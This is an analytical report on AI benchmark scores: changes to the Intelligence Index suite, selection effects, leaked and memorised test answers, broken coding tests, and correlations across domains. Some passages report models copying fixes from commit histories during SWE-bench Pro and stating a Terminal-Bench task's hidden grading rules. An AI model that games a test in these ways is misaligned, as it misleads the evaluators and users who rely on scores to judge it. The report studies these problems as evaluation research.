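The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the scores in a suite. In its January version, 4.0, it had ten tests, according to VentureBeat. By October not one of them remained in its original form, as the version history that Artificial Analysis publishes makes clear:

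| Version | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 (June) | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 4.2 (September) | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 (September) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 (October) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset) |

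AA-Omniscience stayed in the index, but its saturated questions were removed and others were revised. The suite also shifted from answering questions toward doing work tasks. The three tests removed in January covered general knowledge, programming puzzles and contest mathematics, and most later additions are long tasks that involve tools or documents.

Artificial Analysis said it dropped two of the tests because of saturation. It removed IFBench, which tests instruction following, because it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough, and then removed GPQA Diamond in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) had been holding back changes to keep the index stable through several major model launches, but it brought part of version 5 forward because the leading models were improving so quickly. It also wanted more realistic tasks and more private test data.

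#### The same models on different versions

With version 4.0 the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. By June the top score was 60. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5 in first place with 63, after changes to the grading had raised scores slightly. A month later it scored 51 on version 4.3, and Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as joint leaders with 53. A chart that joined these scores into one line would show the best score falling ten points over that month, while newer models were overtaking Opus 5.

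Changing the suite can also change the gap between two models. On version 4.2 of the index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, from the same month, it was 6 points ahead, scoring 53 to Sol's 47. Most of this 2-point increase could come from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra led by 19.2 percentage points. That test has a weight of 10%, so it contributes 1.9 points to the gap.

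New tests don't always lower scores. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5, while some other models' scores fell steeply.

#### The gap to open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it. In October Artificial Analysis reported that the best of these models trailed the overall leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5. Much of this change comes from the new tests rather than from open-weight developers falling behind.

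The best open-weight model on version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Two tests that were not in version 4.3, each with a weight of 15%, account for more than half of this 12-point gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and Opus 5.5 scored 59%, which contributes 3.75 points. On FrontierCode 2.0, no open-weight model scored above 28% and Opus 5.5 scored 46%, which contributes at least 2.7 points. HLE-Diamond contributes another 3.1 points, though its predecessor had the same weight and may already have produced some of that difference.

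The 12-point figure also depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model before its developer had released the weights. The best models with released weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader. GLM-5.3 had been at most 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra on version 4.3 in September, when it scored at least 42, but was 25 points behind it on version 5.

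Which version gives the better estimate depends on why the gap differs between them. Open-weight developers may have tuned their models to well-known public tests, so that the true distance showed only on unfamiliar ones. That may be part of it, but two of the largest gaps were on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private. The models may also really be closer in some kinds of work than in others. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of all on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was far behind on scientific work in a similar environment. If the gap does vary by kind of work, no single number describes it, and its size depends on how much weight the suite gives to each kind.

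#### Six leaders on nine tests

Version 5 gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. At its launch in October, six models from five developers led at least one test:

| Test | What models do | Weight | Tasks | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects that last several weeks | 15% | 91 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1812 Elo) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | 657 | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
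| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a maintainer would accept | 15% | 132 | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs in a terminal | 10% | 66 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work in a terminal | 15% | 70 | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | 40 | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
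| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions, with a penalty for errors | 15% | 3,000 | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions from many subjects | 10% | 1,000 | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

AA-Briefcase has no fixed maximum. Its Elo rating combines comparisons between models' outputs with results on a checklist. To include the rating in its index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so the leader's 1812 counts as about 66%. Artificial Analysis may change these two constants as models improve, which would keep the test useful but make new scores incomparable with earlier ones.

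Different models lead different tests, which is evidence against one model being better at everything. Kimi K3.1 Pro led one test despite being 12 points behind overall. Some of this variety is probably luck. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 4 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, or about three tasks out of 70, and led GPT-6.1 Sol by about one question on the physics test.

A test can rank the leading models poorly even when their scores are well below the maximum. Terminal-Bench-Science was close to saturation among its top models on the day it joined the index. The first and third models scored 63% and 58%. Based on the 70 tasks alone, the saturation index for these scores is about 0.69, just under the threshold for high saturation. Artificial Analysis ran each task three times, which reduces the noise. If the repeats were as informative as new tasks, the saturation index would be 0.33.

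The rankings soon changed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 came out in November, so the score is probably from version 5.0.1, which differs from version 5.0 only in how it grades the physics test.

### Why new tests start low and rise fast

Test makers want tasks that current models fail, since a test that every model passes is of little use for comparing them. Scores at launch are therefore low partly because of how the tasks were selected, and they shouldn't be treated as the models' typical level in that domain.

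The physics test in version 5 makes the effect easy to calculate. CritPt v2 has 70 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts and kept the other 40. A model that solves all 30 of the removed questions and scores 72% on the remaining 40 has an overall score of

(30 + 0.72 × 40) / 70 = 84%

Dropping the 30 easy questions from the 70-question test lowers the model's score by 12 points. If two models both solve all 30, the gap between their scores is 1.75 times as large (70/40) on the remaining 40 questions as on the full test. Later gains are larger by the same factor. If the model went on to solve every question, its score would rise by 28 points on the subset and 16 on the full test.

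The S-shaped relation between capability and score adds to this. On the logistic curve described earlier, the slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction, so it is about five times as steep at 40% as at 95%. If a suite replaces a test at 95% with an equally steep one at 40%, the same improvement in the models will add about five times as many points. A suite that keeps making such replacements will keep showing fast progress, even if the models are improving at a constant or slowing pace.

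Chance can also raise scores on a test made up of questions that models previously failed. Suppose a test maker gives a model many questions that it has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and keeps only those it gets wrong. The model's score at launch is zero, but on a second run it would score about 50% without having improved. CritPt's rule avoids most of this problem because it removed a question only if every model solved it on every attempt.

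The later rise is still real, because once the questions are fixed, a higher score from a new model usually means that it can solve tasks its predecessors couldn't. If the old models score 45% and the new one scores 70% under the same conditions, selection explains why there was room for the gain, but not the gain itself. Selection does make the pattern weaker evidence of how fast models improve. Tests tend to enter a suite when models are just beginning to succeed at them and leave when scores reach the ceiling, so the suite mostly records the fastest part of each rise.

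Suites have little reason to include a task that every model fails completely, because it doesn't help rank the models. Domains where models make no progress for years could be missing for that reason, which would make improvement look more consistent than it is. Domains can also disappear after models succeed in them. The Intelligence Index has had no test devoted to mathematics since it dropped AIME 2025 in January, so it can no longer show whether mathematics is keeping pace with the other domains.

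#### What an unselected test would require

To avoid these effects, researchers would have to choose tasks without knowing how models perform on them. They could define a population of tasks, such as all the assignments that a sample of accountants completed in a given month, and draw from it at random. They would have to keep every task they drew, including those that all models or no models solve. They would also have to test models from several years on the same tasks with the same harness, and decide in advance when to retire the test.

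Such a test would also need about 1,600 tasks to separate scores of 92% and 90% by two standard errors, while most of version 5's tests have 40 to 132. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at maximum effort, so a single run would cost about $16,000. Many of the tasks would be too easy or too hard to distinguish two frontier models, so companies that publish rankings have little incentive to pay for them.

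Defining the population to sample from is a harder problem than the money. Accountants' assignments can be listed, at least in principle, but no one has a list of all mathematics problems or all facts worth knowing from which to draw a fair sample. Raji and colleagues' objection to general benchmarks applies here too, because somebody has to decide what belongs in the collection.

Some easier measures would help keep results comparable when tests change. A publisher can report results on the full set of questions alongside the filtered one, as Artificial Analysis does by listing all 70 questions of CritPt v2 as a separate evaluation. Artificial Analysis also continues to run IFBench and GDPval-AA outside its index, which preserves their records, but it has ended active reporting for MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, so those records stop. Running older models on new tests would give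 the old and new tests some models in common, and statistical methods can then use those models' results to place the tests on a common scale.

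## Checking for leaked answers and faulty tests

A model can score higher on a benchmark without being better at the work it is meant to measure. The model may have learned the answers during training, or it may look them up during the test. Mistakes in the test can also raise or lower a score. In 2026 researchers found each of these problems in prominent benchmarks, so better models may explain less of the rise in some scores than they appear to.

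### How a score can rise without the ability

In the simplest kind of leak, somebody posts a benchmark's questions and answers online, a developer collects the page as training data, and the model learns them word for word. Developers can search their data for exact copies and delete them, but paraphrased questions also circulate. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) simulates this second kind of leak by paraphrasing all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K while keeping every number and final answer. A search for the original sentences would miss these paraphrases, even though a model trained on them sees all the answers.

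Sometimes the answer is public for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that open-source projects have already fixed, so the corrected code and the release notes are online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, although the problem report doesn't specify it. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software.

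Models with tools can also find answers while they take the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, which record all past changes to the code. Over half of the apparent successes on that test may reflect retrieved answers, according to Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog repeating someone else's finding.

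A developer can also prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions, by writing similar examples, training the model on its answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), from the research group GAIR, calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" only for training on the test's own examples. Benchmaxxing can teach a model a real skill, and the score is misleading only to the extent that the skill fails on tasks that look different from the test.

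### Comparing a test with a twin

A model that has memorised a test should do worse on a new test of the same difficulty. In 2024 researchers checked for this by commissioning GSM1k, 1,000 grade-school maths problems designed to mirror GSM8K. They matched the two sets on human solve rate, number of steps and size of answers. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, but frontier models showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own examples tended to have larger gaps (r² = 0.36), which suggests that memorisation explains part of the drop.

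For a model that solves about 80% of the problems in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so chance could easily produce a drop of 2 points but not one of 8. Even a large drop may have causes other than leaked answers. The new problems may be harder in some way that wasn't matched, or the model may have adapted to GSM8K's style of wording without having seen its test questions.

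Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. Kearns cites it among several studies in which seemingly meaningless changes shifted scores drastically. A drop in score on altered questions doesn't show whether the model had memorised the originals or is easily confused by unfamiliar numbers. Either way, the original score overstated how well the model does arithmetic problems in general.

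Later studies have repeated the check on newer models, with mixed results. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced terms in a logic test, for instance "animal" with "angel". The small model Falcon3 10B scored significantly lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't, and in one of four prompting conditions its accuracy rose from 89.7% to 99.3%. Leaked answers can't explain a higher score on the reworded test, so changes of wording evidently affect scores for other reasons too.

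The most recent comparison uses DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned, which limits contamination, as Epoch AI notes. MaxxBench, published in October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks. In a replication, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper presents this as a sign of overfitting to familiar tasks. But the altered tasks may also be harder, which would lower every model's score. If added difficulty explained all of DeepSeek's 13.3-point drop and lowered Kimi's score by the same amount, only 2.5 points of Kimi's drop would be left unexplained. Results from a model that finished training before DeepSWE appeared would help distinguish overfitting from added difficulty.

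### Using questions that are newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so testers can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training ended. A sharp fall in scores at that date points to a leak. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions with ones based on recent material.

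The comparison assumes that old and new problems are equally hard, which contest organisers don't guarantee. It also depends on knowing when training ended, and developers often keep adjusting a model after the date they announce. Questions stay new only for a short time, so the test constantly needs more of them. Scores from different years are then based on different questions, which brings back the problem of comparing scores from one test to the next.

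A more radical way to prevent leaks is to use problems that nobody has solved. In September Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open as of August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. There is no complete answer to leak, although a model may have been trained on partial results. However, such a test doesn't measure performance on ordinary mathematics, and checking a new proof can take experts a long time. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes another test of research mathematics, for which graders met at Harvard for two days. They accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, and some answers were borderline by that standard.

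### Asking the model to write out the test

The most direct evidence of a leak is a model reproducing test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looks for this in base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The tester gives the model a few solved examples and one test question, then lets it keep writing after it has answered. A test item counts as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the continuation contains its complete question, all the options or context, and the reference answer.

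ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, answered one HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions. It even reproduced a misspelling, "examble". The shares of leaked items differ enormously between models:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
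| OpenBookQA (knowledge) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA-Main (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first to last when leaked questions earn no credit. That adjustment is harsh, because it assumes the model would have failed every leaked question without the leak. On GSM8K, it cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The remaining 17.2% comes from the 19.9% of questions that the model did not write out. It solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the questions it did not write out were clean and equally hard, the leak added only about 5 points. But they may not be clean, since a model can have memorized an answer without reciting the question. The true effect on GSM8K could be anywhere from 5 to 74 points.

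The method can also produce false alarms. It flagged 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked for each of the four models, but this benchmark pairs sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can easily produce the other. Finding no matches doesn't prove the training data were clean, because the method misses paraphrases and anything the model learned but happens not to write.

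Researchers can rarely run this check on commercial frontier models because they can access them only as finished assistants. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) instead tests whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 can guess parts of a test question that can't be worked out from its meaning. All three guessed correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. They sometimes guessed correctly on the new questions too, probably because the options followed a pattern. Correct guesses on an old benchmark therefore suggest a leak only if they are more frequent than on new questions.

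Another approach measures how a model's predictions change when it first sees other examples from the same benchmark. Examples usually make the correct text more likely, but they can disrupt the recall of memorised text. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four small models and found that examples made the correct text less likely for 21% to 78% of GSM8K questions, depending on the model, and for less than 10% of questions in two control datasets. The share was zero on a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operators, which the paper takes as proof of memorisation. This last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the examples teach the model what the new operators mean and so would help whether or not it had memorised GSM8K.

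#### Recalling the marking rules

Agentic tasks can leak less obviously, through the hidden tests that mark the result. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges given. When testers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges, so this answer alone could come from general knowledge. But in the November report that first described the behaviour, Schaeffer and Räuker also changed a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept applying the old rule, which is hard to explain by general knowledge.

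The replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are approximate. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had failed all nine tasks without the hidden rules, its leading score of 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October would have been about 53%, below GPT-6 Astra's 57.9%.

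### Two audits of coding tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to try to fix faults in the original SWE-bench. Three experts independently checked each of 1,699 problems from the original, and OpenAI kept 500 that passed. The model has no access to the tests, which check that its change solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

By February 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It took the 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

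- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that the task never mentioned. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered additional work. One task describes a single bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI picked because they had caused trouble. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%, not far above where progress had slowed. The apparent plateau may therefore have come largely from the test.

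Claude Fable 5 then scored 95% in June, solving 475 problems. Even if it solved all 418 problems outside the faulty group, it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Some of these may have required only a lucky or well-informed guess at what a maintainer would do, but memory of the published fixes would explain the passes at least as well.

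OpenAI found such memories in all three frontier models it examined. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the text of a task and its fix from little more than the task's number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases. The published examples prove that leaks exist in all three models, but OpenAI gives no rate per model, so we can't tell from them how many points each model gained.

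OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Only flagged tasks received a full review, so any broken tasks that the filter missed would add to that figure.

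*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The engineers judged the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks to be inadequate tests, which let incomplete fixes through.

#### Why faults move scores both ways

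Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 70 are sound. Another 20 have tests that reject any solution that doesn't match details the task doesn't state, and the last 10 have tests that accept anything. These proportions are invented, but the total share of faulty tasks, 30%, is close to OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | Sound tasks passed | Too strict | Too lax | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
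| Can do 70% of the work | 49 | 0 | 10 | 59 |
| Can do 50% of the work | 35 | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| Can do 50%, and remembers the hidden details | 35 | 20 | 10 | 65 |

The faults lower the strongest model's score by 11 points. They would raise the score of a model that could do only 10% of the work by 7 points, since it would pass 7 sound tasks and all 10 lax ones. Without leaks, the faults narrow the gap between the first two models from 20 points to 14 but don't change their order. With a leak, the weaker model overtakes the stronger one. Strict tests are therefore especially harmful when answers have leaked, because only models that have seen the answers can pass them.

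### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath avoids many of these problems because mathematicians wrote its questions for the benchmark and all but twelve remain unpublished. But many of the questions had errors. Epoch AI originally estimated from a second round of reviews that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final figure, after human review, at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 questions and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7.

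Scores rose afterwards, as expected if a wrong answer key had been rejecting right answers. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing firm's article that compiles figures from several leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4. It attributes most of the increase to the correction. However, a score of 35% on 50 problems is about 18 correct answers, and solving all 12 corrected problems as well would bring GPT-5.5 only to about 30 out of 43, or 69%. Different test settings or chance therefore probably contributed too.

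The same reasoning applies to the rise on Tier 4 from below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 88% for Claude Fable 5. The first score comes from the faulty version and the second from the corrected one. Opus 4.5 answered at most five problems correctly on the faulty version. Even if it had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored about 40% on the new version, so the improvement in mathematics would still be at least 48 points.

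The correction also helps check for leaks. A model that had memorised the old answer key would have lost points for repeating its errors once Epoch AI fixed them, but GPT-5.5's score went up. The model probably had not memorised many of the faulty answers, though it could still have learned from the correct ones.

That possibility deserves attention because OpenAI has access to much of the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50. Epoch AI also withholds 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, according to Digital Applied. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best result in June, about ten points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and OpenAI's access can't explain that result.

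### Could leaks explain the broad rise?

Most well-known tests are public, and developers train on much of the public internet, so scores in every domain could rise together even if models learned little that was general. This can happen to a single model. Leaked tests in code, knowledge, mathematics and science made ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base look like the best all-rounder of the four models.

Leaks are a much less convincing explanation for the whole trend. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base kept nearly all of their points when leaked items earned no credit, so models can score well on these tests without much visible help from leaks. Frontier models have also improved greatly where they could not have read the answers in advance, as in Claude Fable 5's result on FrontierMath and the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose scored games are unpublished. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience,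 a test of factual knowledge, and removed the public questions, the median model lost only 0.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a large benefit from leaks.

Private tests rule out memorised answers more effectively than they rule out narrow training. A developer who knows what ARC-AGI-3 looks like can build thousands of similar games to train on. Privacy also depends on trust, because testers usually have to send the questions to the developer's servers to run the model. Fewer outsiders can look for mistakes in a private test, which may be one reason FrontierMath's errors lasted so long.

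Leaks matter more for comparisons between models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a possible loss of 14 points is enough to change which model leads, and is more than half of the 23-point rise between June and November. A gain of a few points on a public test is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless scores also rise on a private or new test in the same domain.

Some domains now have such tests. In October Artificial Analysis reported that 60% of its index relied on private questions or held-out answers, the first time they had made up the majority. Protection is uneven across domains:

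| Domain | Better protected tests | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (private), DeepSWE (newly written) | Both SWE-bench sets draw on public fixes; models may recall Terminal-Bench's hidden rules |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath (mostly private), FrontierMath Erdős (unsolved problems) | GSM8K is public and has leaked |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (private) | At least one model has memorised much of GPQA; Terminal-Bench-Science is not private |
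| Factual knowledge | AA-Omniscience (mostly private) | HLE-Diamond is not private |
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 (unpublished games) | Developers can train on similar games |
| Office work | GDPval (experts wrote the tasks privately) | Graders' judgement affects the score |
| Computer use | No established private test | OSWorld has no independent twin to check it against |

The evidence that improvement is real is strongest in mathematics and abstract puzzles, where models have made large gains on unpublished tasks. Science and coding have suitable tests, but the private ones in the index are too recent to show a long trend. For computer use, the evidence comes almost entirely from OSWorld, and nobody appears to have published a check of whether models have become better at operating a computer or only more familiar with OSWorld's tasks.

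## Testing whether scores in different domains move together

Models that score well in one domain usually score well in others. Researchers have found this in samples ranging from 29 to more than 4,000 models. But these samples mix old models with new ones, or small models with large ones, which makes the correlation look stronger than it is. When researchers correct for age or size, the correlation weakens but doesn't disappear.

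### Comparing the order of the models

To calculate a rank correlation, researchers replace each score with the model's position on that test. If there are no ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two positions. For the invented models A to E, only D and E swapped places between coding and knowledge. Each has a d of 1, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The formula ignores how far apart the scores are, which suits benchmarks because equal gains in points are not equal progress.

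Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for every pair in a set of 17 benchmarks, each pair with at least five models in common, and found a median of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. In one passage of the write-up, the number of benchmarks is given as 15 and these last two figures are swapped, but the figures as given here match Epoch AI's newsletter.

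If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 between two tests means that, for two models picked at random, the one that is better on the first test is also better on the second about 75% of the time. For a correlation of 0.79 the figure is about 80%, and for unrelated tests it is 50%. So a coding score predicts the order of models in mathematics almost as well as it predicts their order on another coding test. In the psychologists' terms introduced earlier, the categories have weak discriminant validity.

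With only five models, the correlation between a single pair of benchmarks can mislead. Two unrelated tests would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median of more than a hundred pairs is less affected by chance, and Epoch AI takes it as support for combining benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Correlations between the index and the benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, so at least one benchmark ranks the models quite differently from the rest, even though it contributes to the index.

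### Looking for a common dimension

Principal component analysis combines the scores from all the tests into weighted sums, called components. The first component is the weighted sum that spreads the models out the most. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. The size of a component is its share of the total variance.

If every pair among p tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

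share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance in their scores. A large first component therefore mostly reflects the average correlation, and the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. The component's weights on each test do add information. If they are all positive, models that score high on the component tend to do well on every test. If some are negative, the component describes a trade-off, where models that are strong on some tests tend to be weak on others.

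*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this analysis to the data behind Epoch AI's index, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance. The twelve benchmarks Epoch AI lists as most important to this component all have positive weights, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

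The second component was much smaller. It gave positive weights to agentic tests such as OSWorld and a factory-building game, and negative weights to two visual tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI used parallel analysis to check whether the components were more than noise, comparing them with the components of random data of the same shape. The first component passed easily, the second was borderline and the rest looked like noise.

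The second component may reflect one company's priorities in those years more than any lasting conflict between agentic work and mathematics. By June 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, had the best result on FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the tests on which a high result had lowered a model's Claudiness score.

#### How missing scores affect the result

Principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, but real score tables are mostly empty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and filled only 23.3% of the cells.

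Epoch AI estimated missing scores from the results of similar models. It first converted percentage scores to log-odds. For each missing score, it then averaged the results on that test from the five models whose known scores were most similar, giving closer models more weight. When a model had results at several reasoning settings, Epoch AI used the highest.

Estimating a missing score by averaging a model's five nearest neighbours assumes that models with similar scores on some tests have similar scores on the others, which is close to what the analysis is meant to test. The average also lacks the model-specific variation of a real score. Both effects probably make the first component somewhat larger than it would be with a complete table. But the method doesn't force all the variation into one dimension. If a Claude model's five nearest neighbours are other Claude models, the estimate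 will preserve whatever those models have in common.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* describes its score matrix as "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark are enough to reproduce the scores approximately. The approximation is rough because the scores come from many sources, and a different harness alone can shift a result by more than 5 points. A third dimension that moved scores by only a few points would therefore be hard to detect.

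### What the factor studies found

Psychologists usually prefer factor analysis, which treats each score as the sum of two parts:

score = loading × factor + part specific to the test

In factor analysis, a factor is an underlying ability that several tests measure. A test's loading shows how strongly its scores depend on that factor, and the squared loading is the share of their variance that the factor explains. The specific part of a score covers effects particular to that test, such as an odd answer format. Kearns explains that principal component analysis has no specific part, so the quirks of individual tests end up in its components.

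*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of the method to language models and used results from HELM. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a public leaderboard that the company Hugging Face ran for open-weight models. Kearns used a later version of that leaderboard, as did *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) is the study closest to current suites and used data from Artificial Analysis.

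| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks | 0.56 | Three, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12, nine of them from MMLU | 0.73 | One general (65.6%) and one smaller |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard | 0.64 | Five, the largest with 72% of the shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 from Artificial Analysis | not given | One (75%) |
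| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks, question by question | not given | One general and one for each benchmark |

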